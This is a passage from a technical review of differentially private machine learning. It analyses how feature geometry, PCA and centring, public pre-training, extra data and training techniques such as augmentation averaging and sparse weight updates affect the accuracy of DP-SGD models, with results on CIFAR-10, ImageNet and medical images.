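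The value of 7.7 for the transformer is also too pessimistic. The proof uses β only to limit the length of the shift, and the scaling limits that length more tightly. If every feature vector has length 1 and the class average has length r, the average squared distance from the vectors to the class average is 1 − r², which can't exceed 1. The theory assumes ideal points of length 1, so we divide by r² to get a comparable figure, (1 − r²)/r². Substituting this for pβ² turns the factor 1 + pβ² into 1/r². This version of the condition, which is not in the paper, requires r to be at least 0.71.

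Wang and colleagues don't report r, but we can estimate it roughly by assuming that the coordinates of a shift vary like Gaussian noise. A largest value of 0.10 among 768 coordinates then implies a squared length of about 0.7, so r² is about 0.3 and the factor is about 3.3. The transformer would narrowly miss even the looser condition. The Gaussian assumption probably exaggerates the shift, since it gives an impossible squared length of about 6 for ResNet-50, where a few feature coordinates must deviate far more than the rest.

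This exposes a weakness of β as a measure. A shift of length 0.3 has a β of 0.3 if it lies along one coordinate, but only 0.011 if it is spread evenly over 768, so pβ² is 69 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. Rotating the features turns one case into the other, but makes no difference to private training with Gaussian noise. Rotation doesn't change the length of the class average, which makes that length a better measure. It is also closely related to s in the model with one signal, because it is the average share of a unit-length feature vector that points towards the class.

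### New examples that differ from the training data

Privacy noise also leaves random weights in directions that no training example uses. If a new example is perturbed, its score picks up some of this noise.

With 768 features, a random perturbation of 0.1 in each coordinate has a length of about 2.8, so it typically changes the score by 2.8 times the noise in a single weight. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the sign of each coordinate's change so that all 768 changes lower the score, by a total of about 61 times the noise in a single weight. In the analysis by Wang and colleagues, the perturbation that private training can tolerate with p features therefore shrinks like 1/√p if it is random and like 1/p if an attacker chooses it. Without privacy noise, a classifier trained on perfectly collapsed features has no weight in the unused directions.

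They tested random perturbations with the transformer's features on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2. They varied the dimension by sampling some of the 768 features or copying all of them. On clean test images, private accuracy hardly depended on the dimension. Adding Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.1 to each test feature lowered accuracy with and without privacy, but only the private classifier got much worse as the dimension rose.

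The result on clean images is unsurprising, because copied features add weights without adding new directions in the data. The perturbation was also severe. If each feature vector had length 1, as in the measurement of β, the noise added to 768 features was nearly nine times as long as the vector.

### Removing dimensions

If most directions contain only noise, removing them should help. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the features vary most, and projecting onto them discards the rest. Ten fully collapsed classes occupy nine dimensions, so keeping about nine directions should be enough.

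Wang and colleagues perturbed both the training and test features, then projected them onto the top 10, 50 or 100 principal components before private training. Using 10 components worked best, while using 100 did not make the classifier more robust. They ran PCA directly on the private features without adding noise, so the stated privacy guarantee doesn't cover the whole procedure. The experiment therefore shows what a good projection could achieve, but not how much of that benefit would remain if the projection were found privately.

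Their theory includes this step for two classes. If the estimated direction differs from the true one by at most β₀ in any coordinate, the condition pβ² ≤ 1 relaxes to pββ₀ ≤ 1. The error β₀ shrinks roughly like 1/√m when PCA uses m examples. With 768 features and β = 0.10, β₀ must be at most 0.013, which takes about 5,900 examples if one ignores constants. (The full formula in the theorem is much stricter, and seems to require pβ₀ to be below about 0.3.)

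PCA on public data uses none of the privacy budget, but it works only if the public data varies in the same directions as the private data. Abadi and colleagues used a private form of PCA in 2016, and *Privately Learning Subspaces* (2021) gives private algorithms for data that lies in or near a low-dimensional subspace. A random projection doesn't depend on the data, so it also uses none of the budget, but it needs more dimensions because it isn't chosen to preserve the useful directions.

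### Centring and scaling

Features can be tightly clustered and still be badly placed. In the two-feature example by Sun and colleagues, a large constant value in the first feature takes up nearly all of each clipped gradient. Their general result replaces the length of the longest feature vector, R, with the diameter of the dataset, which is the greatest distance between any two feature vectors. For plain DP-SGD, the bound on the excess loss is proportional to

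R · √(rank · log(1/δ)) / (nε),

where the rank is the number of independent directions in the features. With preprocessing, the diameter takes the place of R, apart from smaller terms. They also prove that no private method can do substantially better than this on every dataset.

Their algorithm divides the privacy budget equally among three tasks:

1. Estimate the average feature vector privately.
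2. Privately find a distance τ from that average within which nearly all examples lie.
3. Subtract the average from every example, add a constant feature equal to τ, shorten any vector that is still too long, and train with DP-SGD.

The constant feature lets the classifier learn an offset on the same scale as its other weights. A better private estimate of the average gradient might not work as a substitute for moving the features, because the gradients of the two classes point in opposite directions along the large feature and so are far apart even when the features are close together.

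Suppose the constant first feature is 100, the second is +1 or −1 depending on the class, and there are 1,000 examples. The longest feature vector is about 100 long, but the diameter is only 2. In the model with one signal, plain DP-SGD at ε = 1 has s = 0.01 and a signal-to-noise ratio of about 2. After exact centring, each example has a useful feature of ±1 and a constant feature of 1, so s is about 0.71. Training now has a third of the privacy budget, yet the ratio rises to about 49.

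Preprocessing helps real features less if they are already well placed. With features from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 70.6% to 71.6% at ε = 1 and from 73.8% to 74.4% at ε = 2. Accuracy without privacy was 78.5%. The gains on raw pixels were much larger. Sun and colleagues didn't count their search for settings towards the privacy budget, and for the new method they also searched over how to divide that budget.

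The features that Wang and colleagues measured also seem to have a common offset. For ten classes, neural collapse implies a cosine of −1/9 between class averages. They compare their measurements with +1/9, which appears to be a sign error, and find median cosines of +0.082 for the transformer and +0.112 for ResNet-50. If the class averages all had the same length and every pair had a cosine of 0.082, their shared offset would be about 42% as long as each average. Subtracting it would change every cosine to −1/9. The actual cosines range from about −0.2 to 0.2, so subtracting the offset would bring the features closer to the ideal arrangement but not all the way there.

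Centring works less well when one class is rare. If 90% of the examples are at e and 10% are at −e, the average is 0.8e. Subtracting it leaves the common class at 0.2e and the rare class at −1.8e. Wang and colleagues suggest dividing each centred vector by its length, which puts the two classes back at e and −e.

Estimating the average privately also gets harder as the number of features grows. The guarantee by Sun and colleagues requires at least on the order of √p/ε examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Dimension-Free Private Mean Estimation is Impossible Without the Covariance* (2026) concludes that no private method can avoid a dependence on dimension without the covariance of the data. Public data could supply the average or the covariance if its features resemble the private ones.

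### Which measurements predict the cost of privacy?

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Adapting to Linear Separable Subsets with Large-Margin in Differentially Private Learning*, measure features by their margin. This is the distance between the boundary of the best linear classifier and the nearest training example, with feature vectors of length at most 1. Two perfectly collapsed classes have a margin of 1. On real data a single mislabelled or unusual example can reduce the margin to zero, so the measure allows for the removal of some outliers. If k outliers are removed and the rest have margin M, their private algorithm has an error of at most about

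1/(nM²ε) + k/(nM)

for ε up to 1, apart from constants and logarithms. The number of features doesn't appear. The algorithm first applies a random projection to roughly 1/M² dimensions, which nearly preserves the margin. It doesn't need to know M or the outliers, because it tries a short list of possible margins and selects one privately.

For two classes of CIFAR-10, the margin was zero on the full set of images, but removing ten of them (about 0.1%) made the rest separable. This was true of features from both a vision transformer and a ResNet-50, and the transformer's margin was larger and grew faster as more images were removed. For example, with 10,000 images, ten outliers and ε = 1, a margin of 0.1 makes each of the two terms 1%, for a total of 2%, while a margin of 0.05 gives a total of 6%. These margins are illustrative, and Wang, Zhu and Wang did not test whether the measured margins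 predict the accuracy of private classifiers.

Effective dimension is easier to compute because it doesn't use the labels. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) defines it as the total variance of the features divided by their variance in the strongest direction. Two features with variances of 1.2 and 0.04 have an effective dimension of 1.03, so they behave almost like one feature. But private training will work poorly if only the weaker feature separates the classes, and effective dimension doesn't reflect this because it is 1.03 whichever feature separates them.

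The best test of this measure so far also showed little connection with accuracy. In *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis*, Tayebi Arasteh, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) trained 27 private models on three sets of chest X-rays, starting from three pre-trained networks. They calculated effective dimension with a slightly different formula, the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances in each direction. Its rank correlation with AUC was −0.07 overall, where 0 means no relationship. Within individual datasets or starting networks, the correlation ranged from −0.43 to +0.52, but each group had only nine models.

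In these experiments DP-SGD also changed the networks that produced the features, so the result doesn't directly apply to fixed features, but it suggests that a measure should take the labels into account. One candidate compares the scatter within each class with the distances between class averages, and approaches zero under neural collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) uses this measure and finds that standard training may not produce neural collapse.

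Even a test that uses labels can make features look better suited to private training than they are if it ignores privacy noise. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also froze each privately trained network and fitted a new linear classifier to its features without privacy. On their main dataset, at the strictest privacy budgets, the new classifier's AUC was 3.4 to 8.0 points higher than that of the private model. For pneumonia, the gap was about 10 points with every starting network. The features still contained information that the private classifier had not used, so an ordinary linear classifier's accuracy can overstate how well they suit private training. A more direct check would be to train the test classifier with DP-SGD on similar public data, at the intended ε and with the same number of examples as the private dataset.

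## When does public pre-training supply good features, and when does it not?

Practitioners who want better features than fixed wavelets can usually take them from a network already trained on public data. As with wavelets, computing the features uses none of the privacy budget. DP-SGD then trains a new linear layer on those features or fine-tunes the whole network.

Tramèr and Boneh tested the linear version on CIFAR-10. Abadi and colleagues had already reached 67% accuracy at ε = 2 with features learned from CIFAR-100. A better network trained on CIFAR-100 raised this to 80.0%, compared with 84% without privacy. A network trained on ImageNet photos without their labels raised it to 92.7%, compared with 95% without privacy. Privacy lowered accuracy by only two to four points, so the choice of public network mattered more than the noise.

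De and colleagues reached 95.4% at ε = 2 in 2022 by fine-tuning a network pre-trained on ImageNet. In *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare that result with their own 96.8%. Their features come from CLIP, a network trained to match web images with their captions. Instead of running DP-SGD, they privately group each class's feature vectors into clusters, add noise to the mean and spread of each cluster, and draw artificial feature vectors from the noisy estimates. An ordinary two-layer network can then train on the artificial vectors with no further privacy loss. CLIP was trained on different public data from De and colleagues' network, so the extra 1.4 points may come from the features rather than the method. On CIFAR-100, Zhou and colleagues reached 80.5% at ε = 8, far below the best non-private result of 96.1%.

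The gains are larger on harder tasks. Without public data, the highest private ImageNet accuracy cited in *Position*, a 2022 critique of public pre-training by Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, is 39.4% at ε = 8. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) reached 86.8% at ε = 1 after pre-training on four billion labelled web images. They also pre-trained a network on ImageNet-21K, which contains 14 million public photos, and fine-tuned it privately on CheXpert, which contains 224,000 chest X-rays. The AUC was 89.2% at ε = 8, compared with 90.0% without privacy.

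### What a public start changes

Ganesh and colleagues cite results in which pre-training helped private models far more than ordinary ones. The task was to turn table entries into sentences, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with reference texts. Pre-training raised the score from 65.7 to 69.5 without privacy, and from 24.3 to 63.2 at ε = 8.

The one-signal model explains part of this difference. Good public features raise s, the useful share of each clipped gradient, from the first step.

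When DP-SGD fine-tunes the whole network, starting from publicly pre-trained weights also reduces how far the weights must move. At the same learning rate, moving a tenth as far takes about a tenth of the steps, and under a fixed privacy budget the accumulated noise is then a tenth as large. The signal learned in private training shrinks by the same factor, so its ratio to the noise stays the same. But what the network learned from public data contains no privacy noise, and the shorter private training adds less noise to it.

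Xu and Chen describe the advantage of public pre-training as a lower starting loss, which takes fewer steps to remove. This fits a private task with the same classes as the public one. When the classes are new, the output layer starts from scratch and the starting loss is close to that of random guessing, so the benefit has to come from the features.

### Is a public start necessary?

Ganesh and colleagues suggest that training has two phases. The network must first find a good basin, a region of weights from which every downhill path leads to a low loss, and then find the lowest point within it. They prove that the first phase can be much harder with privacy, using an artificial problem in which the weights have two parts. The second part doesn't affect the loss until the first is nearly right.

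For a size parameter p, the first part has p⁴ weights and the second has p. There are p public examples, p² private ones, and ε = 1. Suppose p = 100, and ignore constants:

- Finding the first part amounts to estimating an average with 100 million coordinates. Without privacy, the error is 1 divided by the number of examples, so 100 public examples give an error of 0.01. With privacy, the error is about the number of coordinates divided by the square of the number of examples, which for 10,000 private examples is 1.
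- The second part has only 100 coordinates, but the loss multiplies its error by 100. The public examples now give an error of 1, and the private ones an error of 0.01.

Pre-training on the public data and fine-tuning on the private data solves the problem, though neither dataset is enough alone. In a second version of the theorem, the public data contain no information about the second part, so no number of public examples is enough without private ones. Pre-training still works because the public data supply the part that private training can't find. This suggests that pre-training can help even under a large distribution shift, as long as the public and private data agree on the features.

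"Necessary" here means necessary with this much private data. By the error formula above, 100,000 private examples would also solve the first part, only ten times as many as in the theorem. (Ganesh and colleagues give p⁵, or ten billion, which is far more than their formula requires.)

Their experiments are consistent with the two phases but don't establish them. In one, a network trained for 60 private epochs on 58,000 CIFAR-10 images and 200 non-private epochs on 2,000 public ones. Accuracy was highest when all the public epochs came first. In another, at ε = 9.8, a speech-recognition network with public pre-training ended up in the same basin as a network trained on all the data without privacy, while a fully private network ended up in a different one. But networks with different random starting weights often end up in different basins even without privacy. A second non-private run would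 have shown whether noise was the cause.

### Does pre-training also narrow the gaps between groups?

Berrada and colleagues compared private and non-private models on MIMIC-CXR, a set of 377,000 chest X-rays. They grouped patients by age, sex, race and combinations of these, and measured how far each group's AUC fell below the whole population's. Averaged over 20 runs at ε = 8, the private models had no larger gaps than the non-private ones. The difference between the two models' gaps was close to zero for both large and small groups, though it varied more among small groups.

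Berrada and colleagues saw the same pattern in models they trained from scratch on smaller datasets, so the study doesn't show that pre-training caused it. They attribute the pattern to accuracy, because a private model that is nearly as accurate as an ordinary one is unlikely to be much less fair.

The result also doesn't contradict the large losses on rare digits. A network can learn the shape of an eight only from eights. Fluid in the lungs probably looks much the same in older and younger patients, so a small age group can benefit from what the network learned from everyone else. A rare disease would be more like the rare digit, but comparing groups by age, sex and race doesn't test that case. Berrada and colleagues warn that a group may need a minimum size before its gap matches that of a non-private model.

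### When the private images resemble the public ones

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini point out that every class in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet. A network pre-trained on ImageNet can already recognise cats and aeroplanes, so it needs the private images mainly to adapt to small, blurry pictures. They doubt that such tests reveal much about medical records or private messages, which may have few counterparts on the public web.

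*On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning* (Thaker, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports a result that supports this worry. One CLIP model classifies 93.5% of CIFAR-10 correctly by zero-shot classification, which means choosing the class name that best matches each picture, without any training on the task. This is perfectly private because it uses no private data, and the results of 95% to 97% in private training are only a few points better.

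Thaker and colleagues then looked for tasks on which zero-shot classification fails, and chose a set of tissue images with and without tumours (PCam) and two sets of satellite images (fMoW and RESISC45). CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was 51.2% on PCam, where guessing gives 50%, 1.6% on fMoW, which has 62 classes, and 56.3% on RESISC45, which has 45. A linear layer trained privately on CLIP features still beat private training from scratch on all three datasets, by up to 67 points on the satellite images and up to 4 points on PCam. Training from scratch reached only about 10% on the satellite images at small ε.

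This is the best direct reply to the critique, but the shift may be smaller than it looks. Satellite images made up only 0.03% of CLIP's public data, but that is 600,000 of two billion images. Zero-shot accuracy can also be low because the class names match the pictures badly, even when the features are good. On RESISC45, a non-private linear layer trained on the same features raised accuracy from 56.3% to 91.7%. The comparison with training from scratch may also favour pre-training too much, because Thaker and colleagues used batches of only 32 images, which are likely to hurt a whole network more than a single linear layer.

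In their theory, public pre-training works when the best linear models for the public tasks and the private task all lie in the same k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional feature space. Pre-training estimates this subspace from public data, so private training has to find only k numbers instead of d, although any error in the estimate adds to the private model's error. Within the subspace, the private model can be completely different from the public ones. But if it depends on a direction outside the subspace, more private data can't recover that direction, because projecting the data onto the subspace has removed it.

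### How the choice of test changes the answer

*Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* responds to the call for more realistic tests by comparing sources of features on CheXpert and on EyePACS, a set of 35,000 retinal images showing different stages of diabetic eye disease. The table gives the AUC in per cent for four of the approaches. The last two use a network pre-trained on small versions of the ImageNet photos.

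| Approach | CheXpert, ε = 1 | CheXpert, ε = 8 | CheXpert, no privacy | EyePACS, ε = 1 | EyePACS, ε = 8 | EyePACS, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer on scattering features | 77.4 | 78.3 | 78.9 | 59.8 | 62.5 | 69.7 |
| Whole network from scratch | 76.9 | 78.7 | 87.3 | 55.5 | 57.7 | 62.0 |
| Linear layer on ImageNet features | 75.0 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 67.7 | 69.1 | 73.2 |
| Whole network, pre-trained on ImageNet | 78.5 | 82.6 | 87.6 | 69.3 | 80.8 | 83.6 |

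On CIFAR-10, ImageNet pre-training gave 94.7% accuracy at ε = 1 and is clearly a better choice than wavelets. On chest X-rays, a linear layer does better on wavelet features than on ImageNet features at every privacy level. The ImageNet features contain less of what this task needs, and privacy doesn't explain the gap, because they lose less than a point at ε = 1. A test that reports only the loss from privacy would therefore miss that the features are poor.

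On the retinal images in EyePACS, the ImageNet features are about eight points better than wavelets at ε = 1. Most of the benefit of pre-training here has little to do with privacy. Pre-training the whole network adds 23 points at ε = 8 and 22 without privacy, probably because EyePACS is too small to train such a network from scratch. On CheXpert, by contrast, pre-training adds almost nothing without privacy but four points at ε = 8, where it reduces the drop caused by privacy from 8.6 points to 5.0.

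The study's results also differ from those of Thaker and colleagues on which layers to train. They found that training only a linear layer was better under privacy on all three of their datasets, by more than 50 points on RESISC45. On EyePACS at ε = 8, however, fine-tuning the whole network is better by nearly 12 points. The batches of 1,024 images in the benchmark study may explain some of the difference. The features may also contribute, since a linear layer can't supply necessary information that they lack.

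Even the ranking of public datasets depends on details such as how the features are normalised. In the main comparison on EyePACS at ε = 3, a linear layer on features from a large CLIP model has an AUC of 66.5%, below the 68.7% for ImageNet features. The normalisation that Tramèr and Boneh used for wavelets raises the CLIP figure to 72.0%. On CheXpert, Berrada and colleagues reached 89.2% at ε = 8, well above the 82.6% in the table. They used a different network, more public images and a more carefully tuned method, so the lower figure is weak evidence about the limits of pre-training on ordinary photos.

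### The rotation test

Xu and Chen varied the shift between public and private data directly. They pre-trained networks on the upright training images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, rotated the test images, and used some of the rotated images for private fine-tuning and the rest for testing. Accuracy at ε = 3 was:

| Rotation | MNIST | CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
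| 0° | 99% | 70% | 91% |
| 22.5° | 97% | 59% | 66% |
| 45° | 94% | 51% | 43% |
| 67.5° | 94% | 49% | 37% |

The ResNet is 21 points better than the small network on upright images but 12 points worse on images rotated by 67.5°. So a better public network may not give a better private model when the data shift.

Xu and Chen report no fine-tuning without privacy, so we can't tell how much of the ResNet's 54-point drop is due to privacy. Fine-tuning without privacy would probably lose accuracy too, because the model would have to adapt to the rotated shapes with fewer than 10,000 images. Privacy would account for 43 points at 67.5° if fine-tuning without it reached 80%, but only 13 points if it reached 50%. The small private dataset also matters, because the same ε requires about five times as much noise with 10,000 images as with 50,000.

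Xu and Chen's theory goes further and allows pre-training to do harm. In their two-patch model, class 1 has the signal u₁ in the public data and class 2 has u₂. In the private data, the signals have turned by an angle θ towards or away from each other's old positions:

u₁′ = cos θ · u₁ + sin θ · u₂ and u₂′ = cos θ · u₂ − sin θ · u₁.

At 90°, class 1 has exactly the signal that used to mark class 2, and the pre-trained network is confidently wrong about it. Their bound on the test loss has the same kinds of terms as their bound for training from scratch, but the term that shrinks with training is now

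e^(−rT) · L̃(θ),

where T is the number of private steps, r is a rate of learning and L̃(θ) is the loss of the pre-trained network on the private data before fine-tuning. If L̃(θ) is larger than the loss with random starting weights, the bound for the pre-trained network is worse than the bound for training from scratch.

Suppose the pre-trained network gives a score of 4 to the right class and 0 to the wrong one on public data. Their formula gives a starting loss of 0.02 at 0°, 0.38 at 45° and 1.2 at 67.5°. Random weights give about 0.69, the same loss as guessing by coin flip, so pre-training becomes a disadvantage beyond roughly 55°.

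Even then, the disadvantage is modest. The angle appears only in the term that shrinks with training, and because that term shrinks exponentially, a bad start adds fewer steps than a good start removes. If one unit is the number of steps that reduce the term by a factor of e (about 2.7), a perfect match removes 3.6 units compared with random weights, while a rotation of 67.5° adds 0.6. Extra steps require more noise under a fixed privacy budget, so the disadvantage is still real. But the theory again compares only upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that pre-training does harm.

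The experiment doesn't test this claim either, because it includes no private training from random weights on the rotated images. Its rotation also differs from the one in the theory, which moves one class's signal towards another's. Turning a photo of a cat by 67.5° doesn't give it the features of a dog. A private task in which a familiar pattern has a new meaning would be closer to the theory, such as one where a word that is harmless in public text marks a serious complaint in a hospital's notes.

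### Is public data free of privacy concerns?

Even when public pre-training supplies good features, the model can memorise and reveal its pre-training data, because DP-SGD protects only the records used for fine-tuning. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini argue that calling such a model private misleads people whose data it may leak. Someone may have posted their phone number for a single purpose, or others may have uploaded their personal details without asking. If that person finds their data in the model's output, the only explanation is that the developers did not consider the data worth protecting.

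Berrada and colleagues acknowledge that the privacy guarantee doesn't cover the pre-training data, but they don't consider this a major limitation because non-sensitive public datasets are widely available and needn't resemble the private data. Using less web data may reduce accuracy only slightly. In one of their comparisons, on Places-365, a set of photos of different kinds of places, private accuracy at ε = 8 was 58.2% after pre-training on the four billion web images and 56.6% after pre-training on ImageNet-21K. However, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini note that ImageNet contains sensitive material, including pictures of children and nudity. They propose pre-training only on carefully curated data or on data whose owners have given explicit consent, but leave open how much this would reduce accuracy.

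They also warn that the best public models are often too large to run on a phone or a hospital's own computers. Users then have to send their private data to a company that can run the model, and differential privacy doesn't hide the data from that company. Thaker and colleagues reply that training only a linear layer takes far less memory and computing power than fine-tuning the whole network. But the large network still has to process every private image to compute its features, both in training and whenever someone uses the model. Smaller public models that run on the user's own device would avoid the need to send data to a company, and developers have released more of them since the critique first appeared.

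## How far can better training or more data replace better features?

A developer who has no suitable public data, or doesn't want to risk exposing it, might still avoid handcrafted features by collecting more private data. Tramèr and Boneh named this option in the title of their 2020 paper, "or Much More Data". Better training methods are another option and have reduced the amount of data an end-to-end network needs.

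### Ten times the data

Tramèr and Boneh added up to 500,000 similar images from another collection to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and trained private models at ε = 3 on subsets of various sizes. The network trained end to end needed about ten times the original amount of data to outperform models trained on scattering features.

More data helps because the noise on the average gradient is proportional to C√T/(Nε). With ten times as many examples N, training can take the same number of steps T with a tenth of the noise per step, or a hundred times as many steps with the same noise per step. Tramèr and Boneh attribute the improvement to the additional steps, which give a slowly converging network time to learn.

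In the model with one signal, both choices raise the signal-to-noise ratio γsn√(2ρ) tenfold. Without more data, the same increase would require loosening the privacy budget from ε = 3 to about 45. Features that raise s tenfold would have the same effect, so on this task the wavelets helped about as much as adding 450,000 labelled images.

That estimate is rough because a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 labeled the added images, and some of the labels may be wrong. The labels also carry information about the original images, so Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that the stated privacy guarantee may be slightly too strong. They consider ten times the data realistic for a language model trained across many phones, but not for most medical uses.

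### Better training on the same data

Two years later, end-to-end networks could overtake scattering features at ε = 3 without any extra images. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, trained Wide-ResNets, standard image networks with more filters per layer than usual. They started with a 40-layer network and added one change at a time, at ε = 8. Accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 images rose as follows:

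| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Batches of 256, no normalisation | 50.8% |
| + group normalisation | 66.3% |
| + batches of 4,096 | 70.0% |
| + weight standardisation | 71.2% |
| + 16 altered copies of each image | 78.4% |
| + averaging the weights over time | 79.7% |

Group normalisation keeps the activations in a deep network at a steady scale. Ordinary networks use batch normalisation for this, but it mixes information from different images, so clipping each image's gradient would no longer limit that image's influence. Weight standardisation rescales the filters in a similar way. Averaging the weights across training steps uses no privacy budget because the privacy guarantee already covers the weights at every step.

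The altered copies are random crops and mirror images. Ordinary training usually uses one such copy of each image in a batch, but doing this in private training reduced accuracy. De and colleagues instead averaged the gradients of all the copies of an image before clipping. Each image still contributes a vector no longer than C, so the extra copies don't weaken the privacy guarantee.

The one-signal model suggests why averaging helps. Suppose the useful part of a gradient has length 1 and the part that depends on the crop has length 10. With one copy, the useful share s is about 0.1. If the unwanted parts point in random directions, averaging 16 copies shrinks them to a length of 2.5 and raises s to 0.37. In practice, copies of a photo share much of its background, so the gain is probably smaller. Xu and Chen also list data augmentation as a way to raise the feature-to-noise ratio.

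With batches of 16,384 and 32 copies, the 40-layer network reached 81.4% on the test set at ε = 8, compared with over 95% for the same design in ordinary training. The comparison with the best scattering model depends on the privacy budget:

| ε | Network on scattering features | Best Wide-ResNet from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| 2 | 67.2% | 65.9% |
| 3 | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| 4 | not reported | 73.5% |
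| 6 | not reported | 78.8% |
| 8 | not reported | 81.4% |

At ε = 6, the Wide-ResNet is well above the 73.8% that the scattering model reaches without privacy. Handcrafted features limit accuracy however loose the privacy budget is, while a network that learns its own features can keep improving. Handcrafted features are still more accurate at ε = 1 and 2, and the comparison may understate their lead, because Tramèr and Boneh planned their runs to end at ε = 3 and took the results for smaller ε from partway through those runs, whereas De and colleagues tuned their settings separately for each ε. But Tramèr and Boneh picked their settings by test accuracy, which slightly favours their models.

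Better training adds little when the features are already good. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* applied the same techniques to a small network trained on scattering features at ε = 3. Once the features were normalised, the other techniques raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 68.3% to at most 69.2%. By comparison, the steps after group normalisation added 13 points for the Wide-ResNet at ε = 8.

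### Medical images

The techniques are less reliable on medical images. In the same benchmark study, altered copies generally helped on CheXpert chest X-rays but not on EyePACS retinal images, and averaging the weights helped only occasionally. The study used four or eight copies per image because of limited computing power. Larger batches helped in 80% of the CheXpert experiments but not on EyePACS. EyePACS has about a sixth as many images, so large batches leave few training steps in a fixed number of epochs.

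On EyePACS at ε = 8, a small network trained on scattering features had an AUC of 67.4%, nearly ten points higher than the Wide-ResNet trained from scratch. The Wide-ResNet does poorly on this dataset even without privacy.

*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) reports even worse results on five sets of chest X-rays. Networks trained from scratch had AUCs between 50% (chance) and 57% at every budget up to ε = 9. Starting from ImageNet weights gave 61% to 79% at the loosest budget. On CheXpert, training from scratch reached only about 54%, whereas the benchmark study reached 78.7% at ε = 8. The two studies used different networks and settings, and evidently those choices can decide whether private training from scratch works at all.

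A network can also learn features without using anyone's data by training on synthetic images generated by a random process. A private linear layer then learns from those features. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* credits this approach with the best CIFAR-10 results without public data. In its own tests, the synthetic features beat wavelets on EyePACS when both fed a linear layer, with an AUC of 64.0% versus 62.5% at ε = 8, but wavelets did better on CheXpert.

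### Records and baselines since 2022

Shortly after De and colleagues published their results, Klause and colleagues combined the new techniques with their own normalisation method and reached 82.5% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training images, De and colleagues raised the best accuracy without public data from 6.9% at ε = 13.2 to 32.4% at ε = 8. *DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) gives the best result at ε = 8 as 39.2%, from a 2023 paper by Sander and colleagues, while *Position* cites 39.4%. Either figure is less than half the best accuracy with public pre-training.

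Hudişteanu and colleagues came close to the record with 38.1%. Their optimiser adds noise to the whole gradient, then updates only the weights with the largest noisy gradients and saves the other gradients for later steps. As the saved gradients add up, their noise partly cancels, while a small but steady signal grows until it is large enough to use. The method needs no public data and little tuning, whereas the record result required extensive tuning and larger networks.

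Many newer methods beat the DP-SGD runs in their own papers but not the DP-SGD runs from 2022. All figures below are for ε = 8 without public data.

| Study | Dataset | New method | DP-SGD in the same study | Best DP-SGD result of De and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hudişteanu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 71.4% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Zhang | CIFAR-10 | 72.8% | 68.5% | 81.4% |
| Shanmugam and colleagues | ImageNet | 27.3% | 24.6% | 32.4% |

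Hudişteanu and colleagues used a 16-layer Wide-ResNet, with which De and colleagues had reached 79.5%. Shanmugam and colleagues used the same type of ImageNet network as De and colleagues and tested every optimiser under an identical protocol, which isolates its effect. But in both cases, differences in training settings mattered more than the new optimisers. It isn't clear whether the new optimisers would still improve results with the best 2022 settings.

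The second row comes from *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (Zhang, 2026). Its method does better at strict budgets. At ε = 1, it reached 64.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without public data, compared with 56.8% for De and colleagues and 60.3% for scattering features.

### Updating fewer weights

Zhang's method first runs DP-SGD briefly on all the weights and scores each weight by its average squared noisy gradient, minus the known variance of the noise. It then updates only the weights with the highest scores and adds noise only to their gradients. Choosing the weights uses no extra privacy budget, because the scores come from gradients that already contain noise.

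Zhang shows that in a single step, freezing weights reduces the error if

(squared length of the gradient in the frozen weights) < (number of frozen weights) × (noise variance per weight).

Real gradients easily meet this condition. In one measurement, the top 10% of weights held 86% of the gradient's squared length. But the condition is too permissive to guide the choice, because it doesn't account for how a steady signal builds up over many steps while noise partly cancels. In the measurements by Shanmugam and colleagues with batches of 256, the noise was 17 times as long as the gradient, so even freezing every weight would meet the condition.

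The one-signal model gives a better idea of what freezing does. Suppose all gradients are much longer than C and a random fifth of the weights stays active. Freezing the rest shortens each gradient, including its useful part, by a factor of about √5. Clipping then shortens the gradient by a factor √5 times smaller, so the useful part ends up as long as before. The noise in each active weight is also unchanged. The frozen four fifths receive no noise, but the network can no longer adjust them.

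This calculation isn't in the paper, but it fits one of the results. Choosing the active weights at random gave 63.2% at ε = 1, compared with 55.2% for DP-SGD on all the weights. Choosing them by score added only another 1.2 points.

Some other difference in the training procedure probably contributes too, because less noise can't explain the whole improvement. At ε = 8, accuracy was 71.9% with a random 20% of the weights active and 72.4% with 80% active, but 68.5% for ordinary DP-SGD, which trains all of them. If the noise in the extra weights were the main problem, accuracy should have fallen much more between 20% and 80% than between 80% and 100%. Running the two-phase method with every weight active would show how much the training procedure matters.

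Scoring could also work against rare signals, since a weight that serves a rare class has a small average gradient. If a weight's gradient is a tenth as large as the noise in that weight, Zhang's bound on the chance of ranking it below a useless weight is uninformative until the first phase has lasted about 40,000 steps. Yet Zhang reports that on EyePACS at ε = 8, the method restored the model's ability to find minority-class cases, which had collapsed under DP-SGD.

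### Noise that partly cancels

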